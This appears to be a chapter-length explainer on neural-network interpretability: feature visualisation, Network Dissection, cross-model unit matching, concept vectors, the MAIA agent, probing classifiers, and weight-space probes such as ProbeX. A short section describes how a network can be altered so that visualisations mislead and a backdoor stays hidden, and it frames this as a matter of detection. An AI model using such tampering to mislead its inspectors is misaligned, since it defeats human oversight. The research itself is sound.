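Reading hidden units requires access to the inside of the network. Because large networks have thousands of units, it also requires a systematic way to find out what each one responds to.

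### Searching for the input that maximises one unit

Activation maximisation is a search for the input that makes one unit's activation as large as possible. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) writes the problem as

x* = arg max a(θ, x),

where x is the image, θ stands for the network's fixed weights, and a is the activation of the chosen unit. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, because they wanted a way to compare what different deep networks had learned.

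The program usually starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the unit's activation. This needs only one network and no labels, unlike training probe inputs for a property predictor.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) list several possible targets for optimisation, including a unit at one position in the image, the same unit at all positions, a whole layer, and a class logit. They found that maximising a logit gives better pictures than maximising the class probability. The usual explanation is that a class's probability can rise just because the logits of other classes fall. If "dog" and "cat" are the only classes and both have a logit of 2, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the "cat" logit to 0 raises the probability of "dog" to 88%, although the image has become no more like a dog. Olah and colleagues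 aren't sure that this is the reason, and suggest that probabilities may be harder to optimise.

One could instead search a set of photographs for those that activate the unit most. Olah and colleagues prefer optimisation because it separates the causes of the activation from things that merely occur alongside them. If most photographs of dogs also contain grass, the top photographs for a dog unit will contain grass too, but an optimised image need not, because the grass does not itself activate the unit.

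Without constraints, optimising an image to activate a unit strongly produces fine, meaningless patterns. These seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Researchers therefore regularise the search by adding a constraint or penalty that favours more natural images. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also discourages genuine edges. They can also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. Searching among the outputs of an image generator gives the most realistic pictures, but it may then be unclear whether a detail comes from the generator or the network under study. Stronger constraints make the search more like looking through photographs and bring back the misleading correlations that optimisation was supposed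 to remove.

A single optimised image can also mislead. For one unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, simple optimisation produced an image resembling the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon similar to the fur in colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues concluded from such cases that single units are not necessarily the right parts to study, which is a problem for the view that each unit has a role.

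### When the optimised picture is wrong

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos et al., 2023) raises a more serious objection by showing that someone can alter a network so that its feature visualisations mislead while its ordinary behaviour stays the same.

A one-number example shows how this is possible. Suppose that natural inputs lie between −1 and 1, but the optimiser may use any number between −5 and 5. The original unit computes relu(−x), so it responds only to negative inputs, and its largest activation is 5, at x = −5. Someone now replaces it with

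relu(−x) + 10·relu(x − 2).

The extra term is zero for every natural input, so the unit's activations on those inputs are unchanged. But its largest activation is now 30, at x = 5. Activation maximisation will make it look as if the unit responds to large positive numbers, although on natural inputs it still responds only to negative ones. A better optimiser would not help, because x = 5 is the true maximum.

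The problem can arise even when nobody has tampered with the network. Training shapes a unit's behaviour on images like those in the training set, but doesn't ensure that the unit behaves consistently on the strange images an optimiser produces. Geirhos and colleagues also report that unaltered networks process visualisations very differently from natural images.

Olah and colleagues already use one answer, which is to check what a visualisation suggests against photographs. In the example, the natural inputs with the highest activations would all be negative, which would contradict the visualisation and expose the problem. A second answer is to tighten the constraint. An optimiser restricted to values between −1 and 1 returns x = −1 for both the original and the altered unit. This works only if the constraint matches the natural inputs, which is easy to ensure for a single number but hard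 for photographs.

These answers justify checking visualisations but not trusting them, because an optimised picture alone is poor evidence about how a unit behaves on ordinary images. Whether such pictures help people more than natural images do is a separate, experimental question. But someone who uses only natural inputs will wrongly conclude that the original and altered units are identical. The difference at x = 5 could be a backdoor, which is why some researchers use synthesised inputs to look for backdoors.

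### Scoring units against labelled images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) avoid optimised inputs altogether in *Network Dissection*. They select natural images in which people have already marked the concepts, and measure how well each unit's activations line up with the marks. The procedure requires no training and no gradients:

1. The researchers assemble a labelled image set. Theirs, called Broden, has 63,305 images and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels.
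2. They run every image through the network and record each unit's activation map. A convolutional unit applies the same filter at every position in the image, so it produces a grid of activations instead of a single number.
3. For each unit, they find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, over all images and positions. They enlarge the maps to the size of the labels and mark every pixel above the threshold.
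4. They compare the marked pixels, M, with the pixels labelled for each concept, L. The score is the intersection over union, IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, which is the area in both masks divided by the area in at least one, added up over the relevant images. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and the highest-scoring concept becomes its label.

Suppose a very small image set has 100,000 pixels in total, and the unit's mask covers the top 0.5%, or 500 pixels. Lamps cover 800 pixels, 260 of them in the mask. The union is 500 + 800 − 260 = 1,040 pixels, so the score for "lamp" is 260/1,040 = 0.25, well above the cut-off of 0.04. White areas cover 30,000 pixels, including 400 of the 500 in the mask. The score for "white" is only 400/30,100, or about 0.013, even though 80% of the mask is white. The low score is appropriate because this overlap is weak evidence that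 the unit detects white when its mask misses nearly all the white pixels. But since the mask is always so small, a colour that covers more than about an eighth of all pixels can't reach the cut-off even if the mask lies entirely inside it.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels for units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, which had been trained to recognise places. They asked people whether each label described the image patches that activated its unit most. Among the units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that first-layer units respond to. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden gets a low score, no matter how clear its role is.

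The most important experiment tests whether single units are easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. An earlier result suggested that they are not, in which case it would make little sense to assign roles to individual units. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if the mixtures were as easy to interpret as the units.

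In the small network, a 45-degree rotation replaces the hidden activations h₁ and h₂ with (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₂ − h₁)/√2. At x = 1 these are 0.71 and −0.71, and at x = −1 they are both 0.71. The first mixture no longer distinguishes positive from negative inputs, although the two mixtures together still contain all the information in the original units. Permutation symmetry only reorders the units and leaves each one intact, so it is compatible with the idea that units have roles.

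This is good evidence that many units have recognisable roles, but it doesn't show that all units do, or that only single units do. Olah and colleagues find that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units. The results also depend on how a network is trained. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of interpretable units. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs contained no colour.

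Bau and colleagues also used the counts to compare networks. For each of several networks, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of the last convolutional layer to recognise human actions in photographs. Networks with more distinct object detectors tended to do better, but the best result came from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which had fewer detectors than the ResNet-152 trained on places. The count is therefore only a rough guide to how useful a network will be for a new task, and the network still needs to be tested on that task.

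### Matching units across models

Hidden units come in a different order in every network, but two units that do the same job tend to respond at the same places in the same images. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) use this in *Rosetta Neurons* to match units across eight vision models. Five of the models process existing images, and three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images from random numbers called a latent code.

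One method for matching a GAN's units with those of another model records the GAN's activations as it generates 1,600 images from random latent codes, then runs the images through the other model and records its activations too. For every pair of units, the method correlates their activation maps over all images and positions. Correlation ignores scale, so two units can match perfectly even if one's activations are ten times larger. The method keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches. Repeating this with other models gives groups of units that match the same GAN unit, and merging near-duplicates typically leaves around 50 concepts. Some are objects or body parts, and others are contours, shading or colours. Unlike Network Dissection, the method requires no labels.

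Dravid and colleagues use random samples as probe inputs to match units, and use optimisation only when they edit images with the matches. To remove the beer from a picture of a glass, they find the matched unit that responds to beer, set its activation map to the minimum, and adjust the latent code over 500 steps until the GAN's activations fit the edited map. Shifting or enlarging all the maps moves or enlarges the subject. When they fit the activations of a GAN trained on cats to those that a photograph of a dog produces in another model, the GAN generates a cat in the dog's pose. The GAN's weights never change, and an edit takes less than five minutes on one graphics card.

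They measured the benefit by reconstructing 5,000 ImageNet photographs with StyleGAN-XL, one of the GANs. The standard method, which searches for a latent code whose image resembles the photograph, scored 13.99 decibels on a measure of pixel accuracy. The score rose to 15.42 when the search also had to reproduce the matched activations from all the other models, which means the squared pixel error fell by about 28%. The reconstructions are still far from exact, but accidental matches would hardly have improved the search.

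However, correlated units may not respond to the same thing. In one photograph of a dog, the tongue isn't visible, but the "tongue" units in two models still responded where it would normally be. The models may share a concept here, or they may only share a learned association between tongues and the area below the nose. Dravid and colleagues failed to find matches in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since matched units between DiT, a family of diffusion models, and OpenCLIP, which relates images to text. Using passages of text as inputs, it also finds shared units in separately developed language models with about 400 million to 14 billion parameters.

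### Training concept vectors and correcting a classifier

A concept may also correspond to a combination of units, which a concept activation vector (CAV) is designed to find. To make a CAV for "skyscraper", a researcher runs images with and without skyscrapers through the network, records the activations of one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights form the vector. This is a probing classifier in Belinkov's sense, except that the researcher is more interested in its weights than its predictions.

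The difficulty is finding enough labelled images for every concept. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) propose a substitute in *LG-CAV*. They use CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, where a picture of a skyscraper lies close to the word. CLIP scores each of 1,000 probe images for its similarity to a description of the concept. The program then trains a vector v in the other network's activations so that it gives similar scores to the same images, by minimising

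average over probe images of (similarity of v to the network's activations − CLIP's score)².

The internal values of the two models cannot be compared directly, so the images serve as a common reference. For each concept, Huang and colleagues select the images with the highest CLIP scores and an equal number with the lowest, and do not optimise them. Selecting by score worked better than choosing images at random. Adding images beyond a certain number brought no improvement.

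CLIP's scores need to be rescaled because the two models' scores fall in different ranges. Suppose CLIP's scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while similarities in the other network have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A CLIP score of 0.30 is two standard deviations above CLIP's mean, so the target for v is two standard deviations above the other network's mean, or 0.50 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.70.

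Huang and colleagues tested the vectors on 468 Broden concepts, using only ten positive and ten negative labelled images for each. On ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, ordinary CAVs recognised their concept with 68.92% accuracy, against about 50% for guessing. The full method reached 77.45%, but without the correction for range it scored only 67.23%, slightly worse than ordinary CAVs. The improvement was smaller on some other networks, such as VGG-13, where accuracy rose from 67.44% to 70.69%.

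They then used the vectors to improve the classifiers. For each ImageNet class, they wrote a concept description that names the class and excludes the one the network most often confuses it with. They retrained the final layer, giving more weight to the training images that scored highest on the concept. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 69.76% to 70.26%. DenseNet-169 gained the most of the nine networks, rising from 75.60% to 76.28%.

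Not all of that gain comes from concept vectors. Training DenseNet-169's final layer to imitate CLIP's predictions, without concept vectors, gave 75.99% and so achieved more than half of the improvement. The ImageNet comparison also lacks a control network whose final layer received the same extra training with equal weights. The vectors probably help a little, but the evidence that they recognise concepts is much stronger than the evidence that they repair classifiers.

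### An agent that writes its own test images

All of these methods fix the inputs, or the rule for choosing them, in advance. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that chooses its inputs as it goes. A vision-language model, GPT-4V, writes short programs that run experiments on another network, receives the results, and writes the next program. This is interactive probing, but the strategy comes from a general-purpose model instead of from training on a collection of networks.

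MAIA often begins by retrieving the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most. If they show pets in bow ties, it might then generate an image of a child in a bow tie, or edit a photograph to replace the pet's bow tie with a plain shirt. It does this by writing instructions for an image generator and an image editor, and never uses gradients to adjust the pixels. MAIA performed worse when it had only photographs or only generated images.

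Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA's descriptions on 100 units from each of three vision models. They compared them with descriptions from MILAN, an earlier system that describes the photographs that most activate a unit without running further experiments, and from human experts, who labelled a quarter of the units. A language model turned each description into seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for images that should not. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's on all three models, and often about as well as the experts'. The test can miss a trigger that none of the descriptions mentions, because that trigger will probably not appear in any of the images. They also built 85 artificial units with known behaviour, which helps with this problem. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions of these units to MILAN's 73% of the time, and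 to the experts' 53% of the time.

They also asked whether the descriptions could fix the bulldog problem. They trained ResNet-18 on pictures of four dog breeds, with each breed usually shown against one type of background, and tested it on pictures with different pairings. A statistical method picked the 50 most informative of the 512 units in the final hidden layer. MAIA experimented on each of these and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. The researchers then trained a new final classifier on those 22 units alone. The table compares this classifier with ones that use other choices of units. "Balanced data" means pictures without the misleading link between breed and background.

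| Units available to the final classifier | Number | Balanced data used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units (original network) | 512 | no | 73.1% |
| Most informative units | 50 | no | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | no | 70.5% |
| Statistical choice | 22 | no | 75.7% |
| MILAN's choice | 23 | no | 78.6% |
| MAIA's choice | 22 | no | 83.7% |
| Statistical choice | 22 | yes | 86.5% |

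MAIA's gain over the original network is the clearest practical result for reading hidden units. Just under half of the gain comes from cutting the network down to 50 units, which requires no interpretation. The rest comes from knowing which of the 50 respond to dogs. However, someone with balanced data can do better without an agent, so the method is most useful when such data is unavailable. The result also comes from a single demonstration on artificial pictures with a known flaw.

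Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to look for biases, by asking it to find images for which ResNet-152 gives the correct class a low score. They call this work exploratory, and it found only broad categories of failure. The responses MAIA measured were class probabilities, so the work is better evidence for choosing inputs interactively than for reading hidden units.

MAIA still needs supervision. It sometimes draws conclusions from a few images or favours evidence for its first guess, and its image editor may remove the wrong object or none at all. Rott Shaham and colleagues also warn that failing to find a bias does not show that there is none.

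Later systems keep MAIA's overall design but change some of its components. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, which builds on MAIA's code to find the visual attributes a model relies on. SAIA can reuse results from earlier experiments more freely than MAIA, and it works with newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses the MAIA agent to name the concepts in a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that bases its decisions on a layer of named concepts. It prompts the agent to conclude after 25 rounds and includes a shorter set of instructions for vision-language models that run locally. In 2024, freely available models were still far behind GPT-4V at this work. MAIA's mistakes could matter more when it names concepts for a classifier, because a wrong name would give users a false account of how the classifier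 makes decisions.

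## The case for probing a single layer

Running test images through every layer of a large network takes a lot of computation, and one layer may already contain the information a researcher wants. Probing classifiers and single-layer probing both rely on this idea. A probing classifier tests what one layer's activations encode, while single-layer probing uses a layer's weight matrix to compare many networks without running any of them.

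### What a probing classifier can establish

In *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze the weights of trained image classifiers and trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the image's class. The linear classifiers attached to deeper layers did better. Deeper layers make the information about the class easier for a linear rule to extract, but they can't add to it, since no layer can contain more information about an image than the image itself.

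The small network from earlier shows the difference. No linear rule on x can separate numbers more than 1 away from zero from the rest, because they include both large positive and large negative numbers. But the hidden activations, relu(x) and relu(−x), add up to the distance from zero, so a linear rule on them can separate the two groups by whether that sum exceeds 1.

The main weakness of probing classifiers is that a network may not use the information they detect. If we change the output weights of the small network from 2 and 3 to 2 and 2, a probing classifier can still determine from the hidden activations whether x is positive, with perfect accuracy. But the output is now 2 at both x = 1 and x = −1, so the sign of x no longer affects the output.

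Belinkov's review discusses several controls. Hewitt and Liang proposed one in 2019 to test whether the classifier is learning the task itself rather than reading the answer from the network. They give each word a random label, so that "cat" might always be in group 7, and train the same kind of classifier to predict these labels. If it predicts the random labels almost as well as parts of speech, it is probably memorising words, and its success on parts of speech is only weak evidence that the network represents grammar. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity.

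High selectivity still doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers can remove the information and see whether the output changes. In the small network, replacing both hidden activations with their average removes the sign of x, since the activations become (0.5, 0.5) at both x = 1 and x = −1. With output weights of 2 and 2, the output remains 2. With the original weights of 2 and 3, the output becomes 2.5 in both cases, instead of 2 and 3, so the original network did use the sign. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to language models in *Amnesic Probing* and found that how well a classifier could recover a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it. However, no input to the small network produces the activations (0.5, 0.5), and a network may behave oddly when its activations are set to values that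 never normally occur.

Probing classifiers are still used despite these limits. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes them among six families of methods for locating information inside language models, and treats changing the model's internals as a separate stage. A paper listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, repeats the warning that linear probes can exploit spurious correlations. It describes a way to rewrite a probe as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's activations without losing performance, which should make it easier to check what the probe responds to.

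### Why a common ancestor helps

A different problem for single-layer probing is that a network's final weights depend on its random starting weights as well as its training data. Suppose that training on dogs raises a certain weight by 0.02, and training without dogs lowers it by 0.01. If every network starts with that weight at 0.80, the final values are 0.82 and 0.79, and a threshold at 0.80 separates the networks trained on dogs from the others. If the starting values are scattered between −1 and 1, no threshold will separate the two groups.

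Horwitz and colleagues argue that most public models resemble the first case, because their developers fine-tuned an existing model, meaning that they continued its training on new data. All the models descended from one ancestor form a Model Tree. Two models with the same architecture belong to different trees if their ancestors were trained separately.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the argument on two groups of 500 small image classifiers. Each classifier learned to recognise 25 classes, chosen at random from the same 50. In one group, every classifier started from its own random weights. In the other, they started from the same model, which had trained for one epoch (one pass through its data) on 25 unrelated classes. They then trained a linear predictor on each group to identify which classes a classifier had learned. Its accuracy was 0.844 for the classifiers that shared a starting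 model and 0.502 for the others, where guessing gives 0.5.

This gap is strikingly large given how little training the common ancestor had received. Common ancestry also helps explain why permutation symmetry matters less within a tree. Fine-tuning normally changes a hidden unit's weights without moving the unit to another position, so unit 12 in one descendant still corresponds to unit 12 in another.

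Adding training models from the same tree improved the predictions, but adding models from other trees made them worse. Horwitz and colleagues started with 350 models from one tree and added models from three others, one tree at a time. Accuracy on the original tree fell from 0.844 to 0.752 and then 0.686, before recovering to 0.724. A separate predictor for each tree worked better than one predictor for all of them.

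This is useful in practice only if many models belong to large trees, and many public models do. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 models on Hugging Face whose documentation names the model they started from. The 20 largest trees contained half of these models, and the 196 trees with at least 100 members contained more than 70%. These figures exclude models that do not name an ancestor, which may well be the ones most in need of identification.

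### From a linear predictor to ProbeX

The simplest predictor for a Model Tree takes every entry of one weight matrix, multiplies it by a learned coefficient, and adds up the results. With X as the weight matrix and a separate set of coefficients for each class k, the score for that class is

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼₖ Xᵢⱼ.

Horwitz and colleagues call this a dense expert. It needs a coefficient for every combination of matrix entry and class. A typical matrix in a vision transformer has 768 rows and 768 columns, so predicting 100 classes takes 768 × 768 × 100, or about 59 million, coefficients. For some layers of the image generator Stable Diffusion, a dense expert for 1,000 classes needs 1.4 billion coefficients, which is twice the size of Stable Diffusion.

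ProbeX replaces the dense expert with a set of learned vectors, the probes. Each row of X will stand for one of the layer's output units and each column for one of its inputs, and the response to a probe u is Xu. (Horwitz and colleagues use this orientation in their proofs but transpose X in the main text.)

Multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the probe (1, 0) gives (1, 3), the first column, and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (2, 4), the second. These two probes therefore recover the whole matrix, and a matrix with n columns needs n independent probes. The single probe (1, 1) gives only the row totals, (3, 7), which many other matrices share.

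A probing method with enough probes can therefore reproduce any dense expert. Suppose the dense expert's coefficients for some class are 5 and 6 in the first row and 7 and 8 in the second. Its score for the example matrix is 5×1 + 6×2 + 7×3 + 8×4 = 70. The probing method gets the same score by taking the dot product of the first response, (1, 3), with (5, 7) and of the second, (2, 4), with (6, 8), then adding the results, 26 and 44.

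So far this has saved nothing, because the coefficients have only moved into the encoders that process each response. The saving comes from splitting each encoder into a large matrix V that all the probes share and a small matrix Mₗ that belongs to probe l alone. V shortens the response, Mₗ turns the shortened response into an encoding, and a final matrix T converts the sum of the encodings into class scores:

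y = T Σₗ Mₗ Vᵀ X uₗ.

The standard setup has 128 probes, V shortens each response from 768 numbers to 128, and each encoding also has 128 numbers. The probes and V have about 98,000 entries each, the 128 small matrices have 2.1 million together, and T has 12,800. The total is about 2.3 million, compared with 59 million for the dense expert.

The price is that this version of ProbeX can't represent every dense expert. It can represent exactly those whose coefficients have the form

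Wᵢⱼₖ = Σₙₘₗ Tₖₙ Mₙₘₗ Vᵢₘ Uⱼₗ,

where the columns of U are the probes. This is a Tucker decomposition, which builds a large three-dimensional array from a small one and three matrices. To prove the equivalence, one inserts this expression into the formula for the dense expert and changes the order of the sums. The terms with U give Xuₗ, those with V shorten it, and M and T do the rest. In the most extreme case, with one probe and every reduced dimension equal to 1, ProbeX describes the whole matrix by a single number and every class score is a multiple of it. Larger dimensions relax the restriction.

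Horwitz and colleagues then add a relu between V and Mₗ, so that the encoding of probe l becomes Mₗ relu(VᵀXuₗ). ProbeX is no longer a restricted dense expert, because it can represent some nonlinear functions that no dense expert can. Deeper encoders did worse, probably because they overfitted. Adding probes made little difference up to 256 and reduced accuracy beyond that.

Each tree needs its own ProbeX predictor, so a collection with several trees also needs a router to choose between the predictors. The router groups models by the distance between their weights in one layer, calculates the centre of each group, and assigns a new model to the nearest centre. This simple clustering procedure made no mistakes in the experiments, which is plausible because fine-tuning usually moves weights only a short way from their common starting point.

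### Results on the Model Jungle

To test ProbeX on large models, Horwitz and colleagues built the Model Jungle, a dataset of 14,000 models in five trees. Four trees contain 1,000 image classifiers each. One of these descends from the convolutional network ResNet-101, and the other three from vision transformers with the same architecture but different pretraining. One transformer was pretrained with class labels, and the other two, MAE and DINO, without them. Each classifier then learned 50 randomly chosen classes of the 100 in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with randomly chosen training settings.

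The predictor has to predict, for each of the 100 classes, whether the classifier's training data included it. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The task is hard because each included class makes up only 2% of a classifier's training images.

| Model Tree | Dense expert | ProbeX |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.713 | 0.842 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.663 | 0.885 |
| MAE | 0.666 | 0.765 |
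| DINO | 0.614 | 0.705 |
| All four, with the router | 0.664 | 0.799 |

ProbeX outperforms the dense expert on every tree, although linear ProbeX is strictly less expressive. The dense expert probably overfits, since it has 59 million coefficients and only 700 training models.

The fifth tree contains 10,000 versions of Stable Diffusion, each fine-tuned on five to ten pictures of one ImageNet class. Their weights are in the LoRA format, which leaves the original matrix unchanged and stores the change to it as a product of two much smaller matrices. ProbeX multiplies these together and probes the result. Half of the models cover 200 classes, mostly animals, with 25 models per class, and the other half cover 1,000 classes with five models per class.

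Here ProbeX learns to place each model close to the name of its training class in the text space of CLIP, the model that relates images to words. CLIP can supply a position for any name, so ProbeX can identify classes absent from its own training. Horwitz and colleagues call this zero-shot classification.

| Test | Classes to choose from | Chance | Dense expert | ProbeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-class set, familiar classes | 170 | 0.006 | 0.801 | 0.973 |
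| 200-class set, held-out classes | 30 | 0.033 | 0.706 | 0.898 |
| 1,000-class set, familiar classes | 850 | 0.001 | 0.382 | 0.296 |
| 1,000-class set, held-out classes | 150 | 0.006 | 0.343 | 0.505 |

Probing one weight matrix gave the best result in the paper, an accuracy of 0.898 on unfamiliar classes. This result depends on the choice of layer, since the second-best layer scored 6.6 points lower, and on the ReLU, without which accuracy fell to 0.564. The same approach failed to identify unfamiliar classes for the ordinary image classifiers. Horwitz and colleagues suspect that it works for Stable Diffusion because some of its layers combine text with images.

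The dense expert beat ProbeX in one case, scoring 0.382 against 0.296 on familiar classes when there were only five models per class. Later work reached almost perfect accuracy on the same models, so ProbeX's low score evidently came from failing to extract available information rather than from a lack of data. ProbeX's higher score on the held-out classes doesn't show that unfamiliar classes are easier, because there it had to choose among only 150 classes instead of 850.

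ProbeX cannot handle a Model Tree it has not seen, so each new tree requires a new predictor. Training one for a single layer takes under ten minutes on one small graphics card. That time does not include producing the models the predictor learns from, which are labelled descendants of the new tree's ancestor. The Model Jungle has 700 such descendants for each tree of image classifiers.

### Adding second-order responses

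If there are fewer probes than columns, some changes to a weight matrix don't affect the responses. The probe (1, 0) gives (1, 3) for both the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the matrix with rows (1, 5) and (3, 0), because it multiplies the second column by zero. *What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) proposes a method, MVProbe, that recovers some of the missing information.

MVProbe then multiplies some of the responses by the transpose of the matrix. Multiplying (1, 3) by the transpose of the first matrix gives (10, 14), while the transpose of the second gives (10, 5), so the two matrices now give different responses. The second number is the dot product of the matrix's first and second columns, which measures how similar they are. The table of dot products between all pairs of columns, XᵀX, is called a Gram matrix. These responses are second-order because they multiply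 entries of X by each other.

Heo and colleagues prove that second-order responses can always separate some pairs of matrices that first-order responses cannot, but they don't separate every pair. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 5) and (3, 3) gives the same responses as the original, (1, 3) and (10, 14).

MVProbe collects responses from four matrices, using a separate set of 128 probes for each: X, its transpose, and the Gram matrices of its columns and its rows. It doesn't need to calculate the Gram matrices, because multiplying a probe by X and its transpose in turn gives the same result. The responses from the Gram matrices can be much larger than the others. For a random 768-by-768 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.1, their squared size is about 15 times as great. MVProbe therefore rescales each set of responses to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which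 raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points across the layers of the four classifier trees.

On the image classifiers, MVProbe reached 92.24% for ResNet, 92.33% for the supervised transformer, 81.62% for MAE and 78.29% for DINO. These scores were 2.0 to 5.1 points higher than those of a version of ProbeX with four times as many probes. The largest improvement came on the 1,000-class Stable Diffusion set, where MVProbe identified 97.88% of familiar classes and scored 97.96% on held-out classes, compared with 35.75% and 52.42% for ProbeX.

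The additional views account for only part of this improvement. On ResNet, a version of MVProbe with only the ordinary Xu responses scored 90.42%, against 81.61% for standard ProbeX, so most of the improvement there must come from other differences, such as the rescaling and the encoder. On the three transformer trees, this reduced version achieved only about a quarter of the improvement. Adding responses of even higher order helped on ResNet and the supervised transformer but reduced accuracy on MAE and DINO.

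### Measuring weights from a reference

If all the models in a tree have the same ancestor, they share most of each weight matrix. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, subtract this shared part before probing. They call the difference from the ancestor a displacement. In the example with dogs, 0.82 and 0.79 become +0.02 and −0.01. The method, DSProbe, is otherwise the same as MVProbe.

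For second-order responses, DSProbe subtracts one Gram matrix from the other. If fine-tuning raises the only entry of a matrix from 3 to 3.1, its Gram matrix goes from 9 to 9.61, a displacement of 0.61. Shin and colleagues show that this displacement is related to what the layer learned. For a single weight w with input h and output z = wh, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w by −η(dL/dz)h, where L is the training error. This changes w² by approximately −2ηw(dL/dz)h, which equals −2η(dL/dh)h because w(dL/dz) = dL/dh. The Gram matrix therefore changes according to how the layer's input would have to change to reduce the error. The approximation holds for small steps and ordinary gradient descent.

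A second version, R-DSProbe, learns the reference that it subtracts. The reference starts as the average weight matrix of the training models and then changes along with the probes. Subtracting it removes any change that fine-tuning made to all the models alike, without requiring access to the ancestor. The table shows the percentage of correct class predictions in the paper's experiments, rounded to one decimal place.

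| Method | ResNet | Supervised transformer | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeX, four times the probes | 89.9 | 89.2 | 77.0 | 69.9 |
| MVProbe | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| DSProbe (subtracts the ancestor) | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| R-DSProbe (subtracts a learned reference) | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

MVProbe's lead over ProbeX on ResNet is 1.2 points here, compared with 5.1 in the MVProbe paper. A likely reason is that Shin and colleagues let each method use its best layer. By contrast, subtracting the ancestor added 5.7 points on ResNet and required almost no extra computation. It made no difference on DINO, where only the learned reference helped.

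It is puzzling that subtraction helps, because subtracting the same matrix R from every X changes every response to a given probe by the same amount, −Ru, and so adds no information. Rescaling may be part of the explanation. Suppose the ancestor's response to a probe is (10, −10), and fine-tuning adds (0.1, 0) in one model and (0, 0.1) in another. Rescaling turns both raw responses, (10.1, −10) and (10, −9.9), into (1, −1), which erases the difference between the models. Subtracting the ancestor's response first gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1) after rescaling. The effect is less drastic in real responses, which have hundreds of entries. Rescaling also can't be the whole explanation, because subtraction improved first-order responses by 0.6 to 3.3 points in a separate test without rescaling.

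Shin and colleagues ran two controls to examine the puzzle. Subtracting a random matrix of the same size had little effect, so the choice of reference matters. They also gave MVProbe a trainable constant to add to each response, which could take any value, including the one that subtraction would give. On ResNet, this constant made no difference when it started at zero (91.11%). But when it started at the value equivalent to subtracting the average model, accuracy was 96.70%, close to R-DSProbe. Both versions could represent the better solution, so the difficulty seems to be that gradient descent does not find it from a bad starting point.

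Subtraction also reduces the number of probes needed. R-DSProbe matched the accuracy that MVProbe reached with 128 probes per response type, using only 6 on ResNet, 24 on the supervised transformer, 32 on MAE and 96 on DINO. It also partly addresses ProbeX's need for a separate predictor for every tree. When the four trees shared one encoder, with only the probes, references and first projections kept separate, the number of parameters fell from 139 million to 39 million, while average accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 87.61%. However, the shared encoder was trained on all four trees, so this doesn't show that it would work on a fifth.

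The Stable Diffusion models gained less, because a LoRA file already stores a displacement from the original weights. The learned reference still raised accuracy on the 1,000-class set from 98.00% to 99.04% for familiar classes and from 97.09% to 98.48% for held-out ones. In both 2026 papers, the held-out classes were absent from training, but most appeared in the validation data that the researchers used to choose which version of each predictor to test. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a strict zero-shot test.

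Their method also relies on grouping models into the correct trees. When 5% of each tree's training models came from other trees, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, and at 10% it fell by 3.6 to 5.3. Clustering by weights sorted all 2,988 transformers into the right trees, but trees in public collections may be harder to separate.

### Comparison with whole-model probing

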